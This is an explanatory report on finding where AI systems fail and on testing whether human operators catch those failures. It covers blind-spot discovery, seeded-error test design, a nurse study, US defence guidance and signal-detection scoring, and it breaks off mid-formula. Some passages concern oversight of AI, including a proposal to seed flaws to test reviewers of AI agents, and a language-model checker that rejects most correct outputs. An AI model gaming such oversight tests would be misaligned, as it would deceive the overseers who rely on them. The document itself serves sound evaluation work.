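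The method assumes that errors cluster and that the available features can distinguish the clusters. If the features do not record colour, for example, finding one white dog does not help find others, and the search does no better than chance. The method can also find only errors that occur in the pool it searches, so a hospital that searches last year's scans cannot find an error that affects only the scanner it will buy next year.

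### Finding groups of inputs with high error

If testers have the right answer for every case in the pool, they can look for patterns among the errors without having to guess the weak conditions in advance. *Slice discovery* algorithms turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar numbers, and then find groups of similar images that the AI often gets wrong. A person looks at each group and tries to describe it, perhaps as "stop signs in snow".

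Nobody has a complete list of a real model's blind spots, so it is hard to know how well this works. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, therefore created blind spots themselves. They trained models to detect whether a picture contained a square, but gave them wrong labels for certain pictures, such as those with both a square and a circle. They did something similar with photographs, where a blind spot might be zebras, or elephants with people. A method got credit for finding a blind spot if its groups covered at least 80 per cent of it, or 50 per cent for photographs.

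| Method | Blind spots found in synthetic pictures | Blind spots found in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

Even the best method, which Plumb and colleagues designed themselves, missed about half of the planted blind spots in photographs, despite the easier threshold. The methods generally did worse when a blind spot was narrow and when a model had several blind spots, often because they merged two into one. A real system probably has many blind spots, some of them narrow. Blind spots created with wrong labels may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

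People can misinterpret a group of errors. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of photographs to 15 computer science students, who described where they thought a model was weak. The researchers then tested each description on other photographs that matched it, and counted it as correct if the model was at least 20 percentage points less accurate on them. Of the 136 descriptions they could test, 51 per cent were correct. The proportion was 73 per cent for groups from Domino and 49 per cent for groups from PlaneSpot, compared with 35 per cent for a random selection of errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random selection was statistically significant.

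Descriptions that fitted nearly all the pictures in a group were no more likely to be correct than the rest. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of pictures of zebras with people right. An algorithm that looks for errors may group the other 10 per cent together, and a viewer who sees only those failures will conclude that the model cannot handle zebras with people at all. For 75 per cent of the groups from the two algorithms, at least one of the three students who viewed them also gave a different description from the others. Testers should therefore treat each description as a guess and check it on new cases, as Johnson and colleagues did.

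Most of this evidence comes from models that label a whole image, according to *GH-ESD* (2025). Researchers know much less about models that find and outline each object in a scene, a task closer to what a car has to do.

### Learning blind spots from human feedback

The methods so far treat each case separately, but a car or robot makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the situations it meets next. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) presents a method developed for such systems at MIT and Microsoft. This work is behind MIT's example of the car that cannot tell an ambulance from other large vehicles.

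A person watches the self-driving car on the road and takes over whenever it does something unacceptable. The car passes nine large white cars without slowing down, and the person does nothing, so each encounter gets the label "acceptable". The tenth vehicle is an ambulance with its siren on. The car doesn't pull over, so the person intervenes, and this encounter gets the label "unacceptable". Because the car can't distinguish the ambulance from the white cars, it records the same situation ten times with conflicting labels.

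A majority vote would call the situation safe by nine to one. Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead define a situation, as the AI perceives it, as a blind spot if the AI's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look the same to it. One correction is then enough to mark a blind spot, while any number of uneventful encounters cannot rule one out. For example, suppose that 10 per cent of situations are blind spots, and that the dangerous version turns up in one in ten encounters with each of them. After ten uneventful encounters, the probability that a situation is a blind spot is

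(0.1 × 0.9¹⁰) / (0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9) = 0.04

so it has fallen from 10 per cent to 4, but not to zero.

In practice nobody knows those rates, and the labels can also wrongly mark safe situations as blind spots. If the AI only observes a person driving, it can record each difference between the person's action and its own plan, but sometimes both actions are fine. The researchers therefore use the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a method for combining unreliable labels from crowds of workers. It first guesses which situations are blind spots, uses the guess to estimate how often blind spots and safe situations produce each label, revises the guess using those estimates, and repeats the last two steps until the guesses stop changing.

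A second model then learns which features go with blind spots, so that it can predict blind spots in situations the AI has not yet encountered. MIT describes the result as a "heat map" of where the AI is likely to be wrong, and the AI can ask a person for help in those places. This step works only if blind spots go along with something the AI can perceive. For example, the car cannot recognise an ambulance, but it might learn to be careful around large vehicles.

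Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in two simple video games, with a program simulating the human. They scored it from 0 to 1, with a high score meaning that it found most blind spots and raised few false alarms. In one game, the player catches falling fruit and must avoid bad fruit that looks the same to the AI. When the overseer accepted only the best action, feedback on randomly chosen situations gave a score of 0.99 on new situations. But real people do not give feedback at random moments, and corrections made during play scored only 0.46. With a lenient overseer that objected only to serious mistakes, corrections scored 0.52 and demonstrations scored between 0.15 and 0.27.

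Demonstrations did badly because good players avoid danger. The expert moved away from bad fruit early, so the AI never got feedback on what it would have done underneath one. This lack of feedback can matter a lot, as it did in the other game, in which a bird flies between pipes. With a lenient overseer, an AI that never asked for help scored −316. An AI that learned from corrections asked for help 14 per cent of the time and scored −125. One that learned from demonstrations, followed by a review of the differences, asked only 5 per cent of the time and scored −373, worse than never asking. A developer of driverless cars should therefore expect to learn more from safety drivers' interventions than from recordings of good driving.

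These were toy problems with simulated people, and real overseers are less consistent. They also miss errors, for the reasons in the previous section, and the method treats the errors they miss as approved. In related work, *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) inferred an agent's blind spots from its actions, and found that random mistakes looked like extra blind spots unless the model allowed for such mistakes.

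### The uneven abilities of current models

The boundary between conditions where an AI works and conditions where it fails is harder to draw for language models. Researchers call their abilities *jagged*, because a model may do a difficult task well and then fail at one that looks easier or almost the same. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that small changes in the wording, length or format of a request can turn a right answer into a confident wrong one. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. A rule such as "use it for contracts but not for tax" would not separate the tasks a model does well from those it does badly if both occur within each subject.

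An AI that performs well on average can still fail in particular conditions. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) reports on small networks that learned a two-stage task and made almost perfect predictions on ordinary inputs. On inputs the experimenters constructed, the networks misplaced up to about a quarter of the probability, partly because they had learned the first stage unevenly. The experimenters could identify this cause because they had designed the task, but developers of a large system rarely know what its intermediate steps should be.

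Several recent methods use one AI to search for the failures of another. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models with questions written by another model. The search alternates between new topics and small variations on questions that have already caused errors, using a rule much like the one for choosing groups of cats and dogs. For the four models in one comparison, it found 10 to 19 clusters of related failures, while existing benchmarks found 2 to 6. Each test case cost less than 10 US cents.

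Huang and colleagues used only questions with verifiable answers, so the method does not cover open-ended work such as advice. In the five models for which they report it, the noise rate, a measure of how many failures did not form a clear cluster, was between 32 and 51 per cent. They compared successive generations of GPT and Mistral models and found that weaknesses had shrunk from broad areas to small specialised ones, such as a topic in atomic physics. This is good for most users, but if narrow blind spots are harder to find in language models too, as they were in Plumb and colleagues' image classifiers, finding the remaining failures of better models will take more searching.

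Training the questioner helps find failures in models that answer questions about images. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), a questioner that learned by trial and error found 126 failures, against 109 for the best alternative, and tested 11 skills that no other method had explored. It found some of these only late in training, after it had exhausted the model's basic weaknesses, so a short search would have missed them. *Differences That Matter* (2025) also found that a specially trained auditor exposed failures far more efficiently than the same system given only instructions. The weaknesses included reading clocks and comparing sizes.

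Testers cannot assume that an AI will fail where another model did. In *FailureScope* (2026), GPT-5.4 and the Claude models failed on at most 20 per cent of one group of word problems about people's ages, while smaller open models failed on all of them.

A simple search for failures can work as well as a sophisticated one. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a blinded test in which a language model queried medical prediction models to find flaws that researchers had planted, such as a risk factor whose effect they had reversed. The language model found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, missing only the smallest flaw in all three attempts. An ordinary audit script found all 24 flaws, but it had a list of established risk factors to check against, and its design all but guaranteed that it would find flaws of the planted kinds.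 A script may therefore be enough for failures that testers can describe in advance. The test doesn't show how many flaws either method would find beyond those the researchers planted.

### Known weak conditions and unknown ones

The search gives testers a list of conditions in which the AI is weak, with an estimate of how often it fails in each. The developer can forbid use in those conditions, warn operators about them, or retrain the model. Testers can also use the failures as seeded errors in a joint test.

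Retraining a model to fix one kind of error can change how it performs on others. Plumb and colleagues cite work in which fixing one blind spot often made others worse, whereas in *HiBug2* (2025) a fix for one group of errors also reduced errors in related groups. Testers should therefore repeat the search after each fix. Cummings doubts that developers can fill every gap with more data, because each new sensor, and each new set of conditions it is used in, may require a large new dataset.

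Testers cannot list or even count the conditions that the search missed. They can plant flaws to see what share the search finds, but only flaws of a kind they have thought of. Monitors that warn of unfamiliar inputs may catch some of the missed conditions, although the National Academies caution that AI models cannot reliably detect such inputs themselves.

Running many tests does not remove the problem either. Suppose a dangerous combination of conditions occurs on one journey in 10,000. A developer who tests the car on 10,000 random journeys has a 37 per cent chance of never encountering it. If customers then make a million journeys a day, about 100 drivers a day will meet that combination without anyone having been able to prepare them for it.

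## Designing a test of people and AI together

Once testers know some of the conditions in which an AI fails, they can show those failures to operators and count how many the operators correct. The result depends heavily on how they set up the test. Most convenient shortcuts, such as telling operators that the AI will make mistakes or including many mistakes in the test, make operators look better than they will be at work.

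Testers should first decide how the person and the AI will share the job. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield while a drone filmed the roads ahead. In one version, a human had to approve the AI's reading of the footage. In another, the AI could override the human, and in a third, the human could veto a route but did not have to act. Changing only this arrangement made a significant difference to the results, and the combined performance did not simply fall between that of the human alone and the AI alone. The "humans" were rules in a computer program, so the simulation cannot predict what people would do, but it does give testers a reason to use the exact arrangement planned for the real system.

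### Choosing the operators

The best participants are people who do the job and have the training that ordinary users will have. They are busy and expensive, so researchers often recruit students or online workers instead. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people accept AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty of the studies recruited novices, and only two recruited people who knew the subject or used AI.

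Using novices as test subjects can raise or lower the measured share of AI errors that people catch. A medical student who cannot see a faint tumour unaided will not notice that an AI has missed it, so the test will understate what radiologists can do. But the student may also check the AI more carefully than a radiologist who has seen it be right for two years, which would push the result the other way. Testers who study only novices cannot tell which effect is larger.

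Participants can also be better at catching errors than the people who will normally operate the system. The engineers who built it know where it fails, and a manager asked to supply staff for a test may send the best ones. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) passes on a recommendation to judge the quality of training on representative personnel rather than on engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. The same rule makes sense for catch rates. Drawing names from the duty roster is safer than asking for volunteers, who may be unusually keen on AI or unusually suspicious of it.

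If experts are scarce, testers can use trainees to find faults in the test itself, such as confusing instructions, and save the experts for the measurements. Testers should analyse the two groups separately, because a large number of trainees would otherwise obscure the experts' results.

### Measuring the unaided baseline

A separate group can do the cases without the AI to measure the baseline. That way nobody sees a case twice, but one group may happen to be more skilled than the other, especially if both are small.

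Alternatively, each operator can do half of the cases with the AI and half without, and every second operator swaps the halves. Operators then read every case both with and without the AI, and differences in their skill largely cancel out. This takes fewer people, but the first half of the session can affect the second. A radiologist who has just seen the AI mark several tumours behind the collarbone may look there more carefully when the AI is off.

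The easiest method is to ask people for an answer before they see the AI's advice and for a final answer afterwards. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step procedure and four presented the advice together with the case (some did both). Asking twice shows when a person gave up a correct answer, but it makes everyone form an independent judgement first, which protects them from anchoring on the advice. Radiologists whose software displays the AI's marks as soon as a scan opens will probably catch fewer errors than a test of this kind suggests.

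Whichever method they choose, testers need a baseline for the cases the AI gets wrong as well as for all cases. Suppose radiologists using an AI catch 55 per cent of the tumours it misses. The AI has done little harm if they would find 60 per cent of those tumours unaided, but serious harm if they would find 90 per cent. An average over all the scans might hide that harm.

### Selecting cases and seeding errors

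The test should include cases that the AI handles well, moderately and badly. Cases it handles well show what the AI contributes and how often operators wrongly override it. Cases it handles moderately show whether performance declines gradually as the AI gets worse or drops sharply at some point. Cases it handles badly should come from the weak conditions found in the search, including some outside the boundary conditions. In 2022 the National Academies called for research on how to test human-AI teams at and beyond the limits of the AI's competence.

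Testers can use errors the AI has made or invent their own. The AI's own errors are realistic, but a hospital's records mostly contain errors that somebody noticed, so a test built from them will leave out the kind that people miss. Invented errors can be of any type and severity, but they may not resemble the mistakes the AI makes.

The best way to obtain AI errors for the test is usually to run the AI on inputs from conditions where it performs poorly and save the wrong outputs. The confidence score, wording and highlighted regions will then match what an operator would see in a real failure. If a tester instead changes "tumour" to "clear" by hand and leaves the highlighting in place, the mismatch reveals the error. Seven of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review simulated the AI, so their realism depended on how well the researchers imitated one.

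Errors that are too obvious inflate the catch rate. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, a 2026 study of AI-assisted writing, avoided trivial mistakes and used errors that an AI could make by misreading the task, overgeneralising or reasoning incompletely. The study tried to make these errors equally difficult but acknowledges that the type of error may still have influenced how people behaved.

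*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a more systematic approach, used to test AI systems that review scientific papers. Each paper has four versions. One is clean, to count false alarms, and the other three each contain a general error, a mathematical error, a numerical error and a faulty citation. Each type of error is subtle in one flawed version, clear in another and blatant in the third. Testers could do the same with scans or software changes, as long as no operator sees two versions of the same case. These labels are comparable only within a type of error, since a subtle citation error may be harder to find than a subtle numerical one.

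Testers should delete necessary information as well as insert wrong information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. Between them the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were places where information had been deleted. Human reviewers may be better at noticing missing information, but a test can show this only if it includes deletions.

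Testers can run a short trial to check whether the errors are suitable. They can tell a few experts that something is wrong with each output and give them plenty of time to find it. If the experts cannot find the error, the case may not contain enough evidence for anyone to correct the AI. That result is useful for understanding the system, but it is little help in judging the operators' vigilance. Testers can also mix seeded errors with genuine ones and ask regular users to tell them apart. If the users can, the seeded errors look artificial.

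Seeded errors could also test the people who oversee AI agents inside AI companies. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the share of seeded flaws that human reviewers miss. They report no published results from a comparable test.

### Building up experience before the first error

Complacency took about 20 minutes to appear in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation, so operators need to spend some time using the AI while it works normally before the first seeded error.

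The most realistic participants are people who already use the system at work. If the system is new, testers have to give participants experience with it, for instance through a practice period in which the AI errs at its normal rate. Participants should get about as much feedback during practice as they would on the job. A radiologist may not learn for months that a scan she cleared contained a tumour, so immediate feedback on every practice case would give her an unrealistically good idea of when the AI fails.

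A demonstration is quicker. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and earned 10 cents each time they correctly predicted whether it would succeed. The experimenters randomly assigned them to see one, three or five failures, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams, and then measured their reliance on the tool. This design lets testers study how early impressions affect reliance, but ten attempts are too few to convey high reliability. One failure in ten suggests an error rate of 10 per cent, and even an AI that errs on 5 per cent of cases has a 60 per cent chance of getting all ten right.

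Operators should practise on errors they would ordinarily meet within the conditions the system was built for. If drivers practise with a car that fails in glare and are then tested on the same failure, the test measures how well they remember the lesson.

People who hear that a study is about catching AI mistakes will look for mistakes. Testers should therefore give participants the same warnings that users get, such as a notice that the AI can be wrong, without hinting at when or how often it will be. Testers may need an ethics committee's approval to withhold the study's purpose, and they have to explain it to participants afterwards.

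A second group of operators who get a specific warning can be a useful comparison. If warned operators catch 90 per cent of the errors and unwarned operators catch 50 per cent, the errors were visible to people who looked for them. If both groups catch 50 per cent, making operators more suspicious will not help much.

### Keeping errors rare

An operator who has just caught a serious error is likely to check the next outputs more carefully. Her response to the first seeded error is therefore the best guide to how she would respond to an unexpected failure at work, so testers should report the catch rate for first errors separately.

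At a 1 per cent error rate, a test needs 2,000 readings to include 20 errors. Testers could give 40 radiologists 50 readings each, with one error for half of them and none for the rest. Every error would be the first its reader had seen in the test, but testers could not tell a good radiologist from a poor one, and nobody would read long enough to get tired. Testers could instead give four radiologists 500 readings and five errors each. They would learn more about fatigue and about each radiologist, but the catch rate would come from only four people.

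Many studies use far more errors than this. In the study of AI-assisted writing, three of the five tasks contained an error. A high error rate is efficient for comparing two versions of an interface, because every participant provides several useful observations, but it inflates the catch rate.

If testers cannot use a realistic error rate, they can at least spread the errors out. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* divided 12 errors among three copies of each paper because a few errors per copy were judged more typical of real papers.

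Testers can also seed errors into ordinary work, where hundreds of genuine cases surround each one. This gives them the real workload and the real error rate. But they need the operators' consent and a reliable way to intercept each seeded error before it affects a patient. Operators who know about the tests may stay more alert, so the catch rate may apply only while the hospital keeps seeding errors.

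### Adding the rest of the job

Operators whose only task is to check the AI will probably catch more errors than they would on a normal day, so the test should include competing tasks.

Testers can distract operators with the job's real interruptions, such as phone calls and questions from colleagues, or with an artificial task, such as responding to tones. Results from real interruptions are easier to apply to the workplace, but an artificial task is easier to control, so every operator can have the same load when an error appears. Either way, testers should first watch people at work and count the interruptions, because a test with too few will overstate the catch rate. With too many, operators may miss nearly everything, and testers will not learn whether a better display or more training would help.

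Testing at more than one level of workload helps because an operator might catch most errors on an average afternoon and very few during an emergency. If the AI's errors tend to coincide with emergencies, the catch rate during emergencies matters more.

Observing the workplace can also expose problems that simulations leave out. The National Academies describe an AI for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as specialists under controlled conditions. It was unusable in clinics in Thailand because of social and environmental factors that its developers discovered only in the field.

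### Debriefing the operators

To find out whether an operator noticed the errors she let through, testers should ask her soon after the session, before her memory fades, and start with open questions such as "Did anything seem odd?" If testers reveal the errors first, some operators will believe they had suspected them all along.

The testers should then go through the errors with the operator one by one and ask what she saw, what she thought it meant and why she did or did not act. Her answers are only partly reliable, since people are poor judges of their own situation awareness. Recordings of where she looked and what she clicked can help check them. For example, if she never opened the patient's earlier scans, she cannot have compared them with the new one, even if she remembers doing so.

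Testers should also check why operators got an answer right. The Department of Defense warns that outcomes alone are insufficient, because tests cover so few of the possible situations, and that testers need to determine whether decisions "were made for valid reasons". A radiologist who overrides the AI because she distrusts it in general will correct a planted error without recognising it, and will probably override correct readings as well.

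Testers should also use the debrief to find out whether the participant guessed the purpose of the test. If many participants did, the measured catch rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary work. Testers should then tell her which outputs were wrong and how those errors compare with the AI's usual ones. Otherwise she may go back to work with a false idea of how reliable the AI is.

### Joint Activity Testing: the nurse study

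Since 2020, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University have been developing Joint Activity Testing, which measures how people perform with an AI across a range of difficult cases in which the AI does well, moderately or badly. They published their largest study in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 and explained it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

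The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, and the task was to monitor patients remotely. Each participant reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care and rated how concerned they were about each patient, on a scale up to 10. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), they always had a display of the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared four conditions:

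- no AI assistance
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. These percentages compare the change in participants' concern with how well they could distinguish emergencies from non-emergencies without AI. They do not refer to the number of patients judged correctly.

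Suppose that unaided nurses rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. If a correct prediction raises their concern about an emergency patient from 7 to 8.8, the increase is 60 per cent of the gap, so performance is 60 per cent better. If a misleading prediction lowers it from 7 to 4, the drop equals the whole gap, so performance is 100 per cent worse. The nurses are then only as concerned about an emergency patient as they would normally be about a non-emergency patient. At 120 per cent worse, the rating would be 3.4, lower than for a typical non-emergency. For non-emergency patients the signs are reversed, so a drop in concern counts as an improvement.

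Averages can hide this damage. If 95 per cent of an AI's predictions were as helpful as the best in the study and 5 per cent were as harmful as the worst, the average would still be an improvement of about 52 per cent (using the midpoint of each range). Morey and colleagues therefore recommend separately judging cases in which the AI excels, struggles and fails.

The baseline showed that participants working without the algorithm found some of its difficult cases easy, so people and AI seemed to have complementary strengths. But when those cases came with misleading predictions, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. Testing the AI and the nurses separately would have suggested that the nurses could make up for the AI's weaknesses.

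Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of predictions, but weaker. Adding annotations to predictions made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. Rayo attributes this to the prediction's solid red bar, which overwhelmed everything else on the screen. The researchers built their own displays to represent tools in current use, so annotations might help more in a display where the prediction is less prominent.

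Follow-up analyses suggested that participants did not reliably recognise whether a prediction was right. Morey and colleagues conclude that the AI changed how participants thought about the patients, and that the cause was not lack of effort or a conscious decision to leave the judgement to the AI. If so, telling nurses to try harder is less likely to fix the problem.

The study's size is a strength, since most of the group's earlier projects had 20 to 30 participants. But more participants do not make up for having only ten cases. If one of the misleading predictions was unusually persuasive, testing another thousand students on it would only measure its persuasiveness more precisely. Most participants were also undergraduates recruited through a course. Morey and colleagues say that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, and their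 analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience. But the sample included only twelve licensed nurses, which is too few to establish how well experienced staff would do.

Ten cases are also too few for complacency to develop, so nurses who had relied on the tool for a year might do worse. But a nurse on a ward can examine the patient or ask a colleague, which might help her recover from a bad prediction. The study measured nurses' concern but not their actions, so it cannot show how often a patient would have gone without care. It also cannot show how often an AI in a real hospital would mislead nurses this badly, because that depends on the AI and the patients.

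Morey and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires expertise and is slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm. They report that every test so far has exposed significant vulnerabilities in a technology that had looked impressive in isolation. They developed the method themselves and do not say how the tested systems later performed in use, so its predictions still need checking against experience.

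### What US defence guidance asks for

The US military has written more than most organisations about testing people and AI together. In 2024 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issued a guide to testing human-systems integration, meaning how well a system fits the people who use it. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing, which is testing done while a system is being built, summarises the guide's 13 concepts and recommends an action for each. Five of the concepts relate most directly to AI errors.

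| Concept | Recommended action | What the action leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary awareness | Evaluate what operators know about the system's limits | How they respond at a limit nobody has told them about |
| Mental models | Evaluate how well operators can predict the system's behaviour | Whether they must predict its failures too |
| Trust and reliance | Measure trust across operational conditions and compare it with the system's performance | How often the AI should be wrong in those conditions |
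| Emergence | Fund free-play exercises and follow up any unexpected behaviour | What to do if no failure happens to occur |
| Workload | Measure normal and abnormal workload, within safety limits | Whether operators still catch errors under a heavy load |

The comparison of trust with performance comes closest to measuring how often operators catch the AI's errors. If the AI fails under some of the test conditions, testers will see whether operators keep relying on it. But none of the 13 actions requires testers to introduce errors deliberately or count how many of them operators correct. A team could evaluate boundary awareness with a written quiz, and operators who pass it might still miss a failure during a mission.

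The 2025 guidebook also lists things to measure in human-machine teams. For the people, these are trust, trust calibration, automation bias, aversion to algorithms, stress and workload. For the team, it proposes measuring how members view the situation, cooperate and share resources such as attention. It acknowledges that people find machine errors hard to anticipate or diagnose, and that measures of team quality are still evolving. Like the CDAO's 13 actions, this advice does not include a procedure for exposing operators to wrong outputs.

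The guidebook is more specific about systems that switch to a backup when the machine-learning model becomes unreliable. Testers must verify that a monitor can detect in real time when the model is unreliable, and that the switch happens promptly. If the backup is a person, they must also check for problems with attention, fatigue, response time and bias. These checks suit an operator who has been called on to take over, but in a silent failure the monitor misses the problem and the operator gets no alert. A test should therefore include some failures in which the monitor gives no alert, to see whether the operator notices without it.

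Defence guidance covers the conditions around the operator better than the nurse study does. The CDAO recommends using more than self-reports to measure situation awareness and checking whether people can understand the system's information during realistic spikes in workload. It also advises testers to consider evaluating operators after a system enters service, because people often become less engaged as AI takes over their tasks. A defence team could follow this advice and add the Ohio State group's comparison of good, moderate and bad AI performance.

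The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational testing, which takes place under realistic mission conditions. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that remove or greatly reduce the operator's involvement. Bainbridge's argument implies that the few people who remain responsible for such systems will have the least practice at correcting them.

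A joint test also goes out of date when the software changes. The National Academies recommend user testing before each update, particularly if the update changes what operators see or how the system behaves. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) limits retests with people to "meaningful software changes" but notes that researchers still have to define which changes are meaningful. The size of a code change is a poor guide, since small changes can have unexpected effects. Testers could instead rerun the AI on a fixed set of cases after every update and bring operators back if its errors have changed. Each retest with operators would need new seeded errors, because returning operators would know the old ones from the last debrief.

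## Scoring detection and response

The simplest score for a joint test is the share of cases that operators get right with the AI's help. That share can rise even as operators get much worse at correcting the AI. In an invented example, operators classify 1,000 cases as normal or abnormal, and the AI is wrong on 50.

| Cases classified correctly | All 1,000 cases | The 50 the AI gets wrong | The 950 the AI gets right |
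|---|---|---|---|
| Operators alone | 840 | 42 | 798 |
| AI alone | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Operators with the AI | 951 | 20 | 931 |

Operators get 111 more cases right with the AI than without it. But they catch only 20 of its errors, or 40 per cent, although unaided operators got 84 per cent of those same cases right. They also make 19 false overrides, so the pair gets only one more case right than the AI alone. A manager who saw only the rise in accuracy from 84 to 95.1 per cent would probably think the operators were supervising the AI well.

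Real clinicians can also become more accurate overall with an AI's help while becoming less accurate on the cases it gets wrong. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalysed seven medical studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. In one study, clinicians judged possible bleeding in colonoscopy videos. The paper's counts show that seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 73 to 78 per cent overall but lowered it from 57 to 49 per cent on the cases the AI got wrong. The AI alone scored 83 per cent. In another study, on colorectal lesions, clinicians' accuracy rose from 77 to 80 per cent, above the AI's 73 per cent, but fell from 52 to 42 per cent on the AI's errors.

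The pair beats the AI alone only if operators make more catches than false overrides. If the AI errs at rate e, and operators have a catch rate k and a false override rate f, this means

e × k > (1 − e) × f

When the AI errs on 5 per cent of cases, k must be more than 19 times f, and in the example it is 20 times f. When the AI errs on 1 per cent of cases, k must be more than 99 times f, so an operator who catches 40 per cent of the errors must override fewer than about 0.4 per cent of the correct outputs. It is therefore harder for an operator to improve on a more accurate AI. Campagner and colleagues found that the pair failed to beat the AI in four of the seven studies, and in all four the AI was more accurate than the clinicians.

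### What to measure

The false override rate is the number of false overrides divided by the number of correct outputs that operators see. Testers need this rate as well as the catch rate, because an operator who rejects every output may have a perfect catch rate.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check another AI's restaurant recommendations. The models caught at least 99 per cent of the planted errors, but one of them also rejected 58 per cent of the correct recommendations. That figure rose to 96 per cent when each recommendation came with a detailed account of how the AI had supposedly checked it.

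Testers should score both whether the operator noticed the error and whether her response was correct. If an AI calls a tumour a cyst and the radiologist changes the report to "infection", she has noticed a problem but the patient still has an untreated tumour. To rule out lucky rejections, Chen and colleagues counted a "right-reason hit" when the model named the requirement that the recommendation violated, which it did in 98 per cent of catches. For AI agents that work through many steps, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists two measures, the delay before detection and attribution error, which includes blaming the wrong step.

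Time to detection runs from the moment evidence of the error reaches the operator to the first sign that she has noticed it. Testers should also record when she completes the correct response, and how long she had before the harm occurred. If the evidence arrives late, the display or sensors may need fixing, even if the operator responds quickly.

An average of these times can mislead because it leaves out operators who never notice the error. Suppose ten drivers have six seconds to brake for a stopped car. Six of them brake after an average of three seconds, and the other four do not brake at all. The three-second average makes it look safe to rely on drivers to brake, although four of the ten crashed. It is better to report the share of operators who have responded correctly by each second, counting those who never respond as failures.

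### Sensitivity and threshold

An operator may catch few errors because she can't tell wrong outputs from right ones, or because she has doubts but needs a lot of evidence before she overrides the AI. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes separating these possibilities with *signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people detect uncertain signals. In oversight, the signal is an AI error.

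The theory assumes that each output gives the operator some level of suspicion. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some errors look fine and some correct outputs look odd. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong and for correct outputs, in standard deviations. The operator overrides the AI when her suspicion passes the *decision threshold*, written c. Langer and colleagues call her tendency to report errors at a given level of evidence her response bias.

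If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of output, testers can calculate both quantities from the two rates:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations. Half of a normal distribution lies below its mean, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84 per cent lies below a point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the operator cannot distinguish errors from correct outputs. A positive c means she leans towards accepting the AI's output.

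In the example, the operators with the AI have a catch rate of 0.40 and a false override rate of 0.02. This gives

d′ = −0.25 − (−2.05) = 1.80

c = −½ × (−0.25 − 2.05) = 1.15

For comparison, if the unaided operators' answers replaced the AI's in every case, they would correct 84 per cent of its errors and wrongly change 16 per cent of its correct answers, giving a d′ of 1.99 and a c of 0. Seeing the AI's output therefore reduced operators' sensitivity slightly and raised their threshold for overriding it a great deal. Most of the fall from 84 to 40 per cent of errors caught comes from the higher threshold, because at the same false override rate, operators with a d′ of 1.99 would still have caught only 47 per cent.

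The counts from the bleeding study show a similar pattern. Seeing the AI's answer raised the clinicians' threshold from 0.27 to 0.51 but hardly changed their sensitivity (0.89 before and 0.95 after). These figures pool many clinicians, so they may not fit any one of them.

Distinguishing sensitivity from threshold helps in choosing a remedy. Operators with low sensitivity need better evidence or more skill. Telling them to be more suspicious would only make them reject more correct outputs along with more errors. Operators with good sensitivity and a high threshold may already doubt the right outputs, and might act on those doubts if overriding took less time or carried less blame.

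Which threshold is best depends on how often the AI errs, how sensitive the operator is and what each kind of mistake costs, as the formulas in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) show. If missing an error is w times as bad as a false override, the best threshold is

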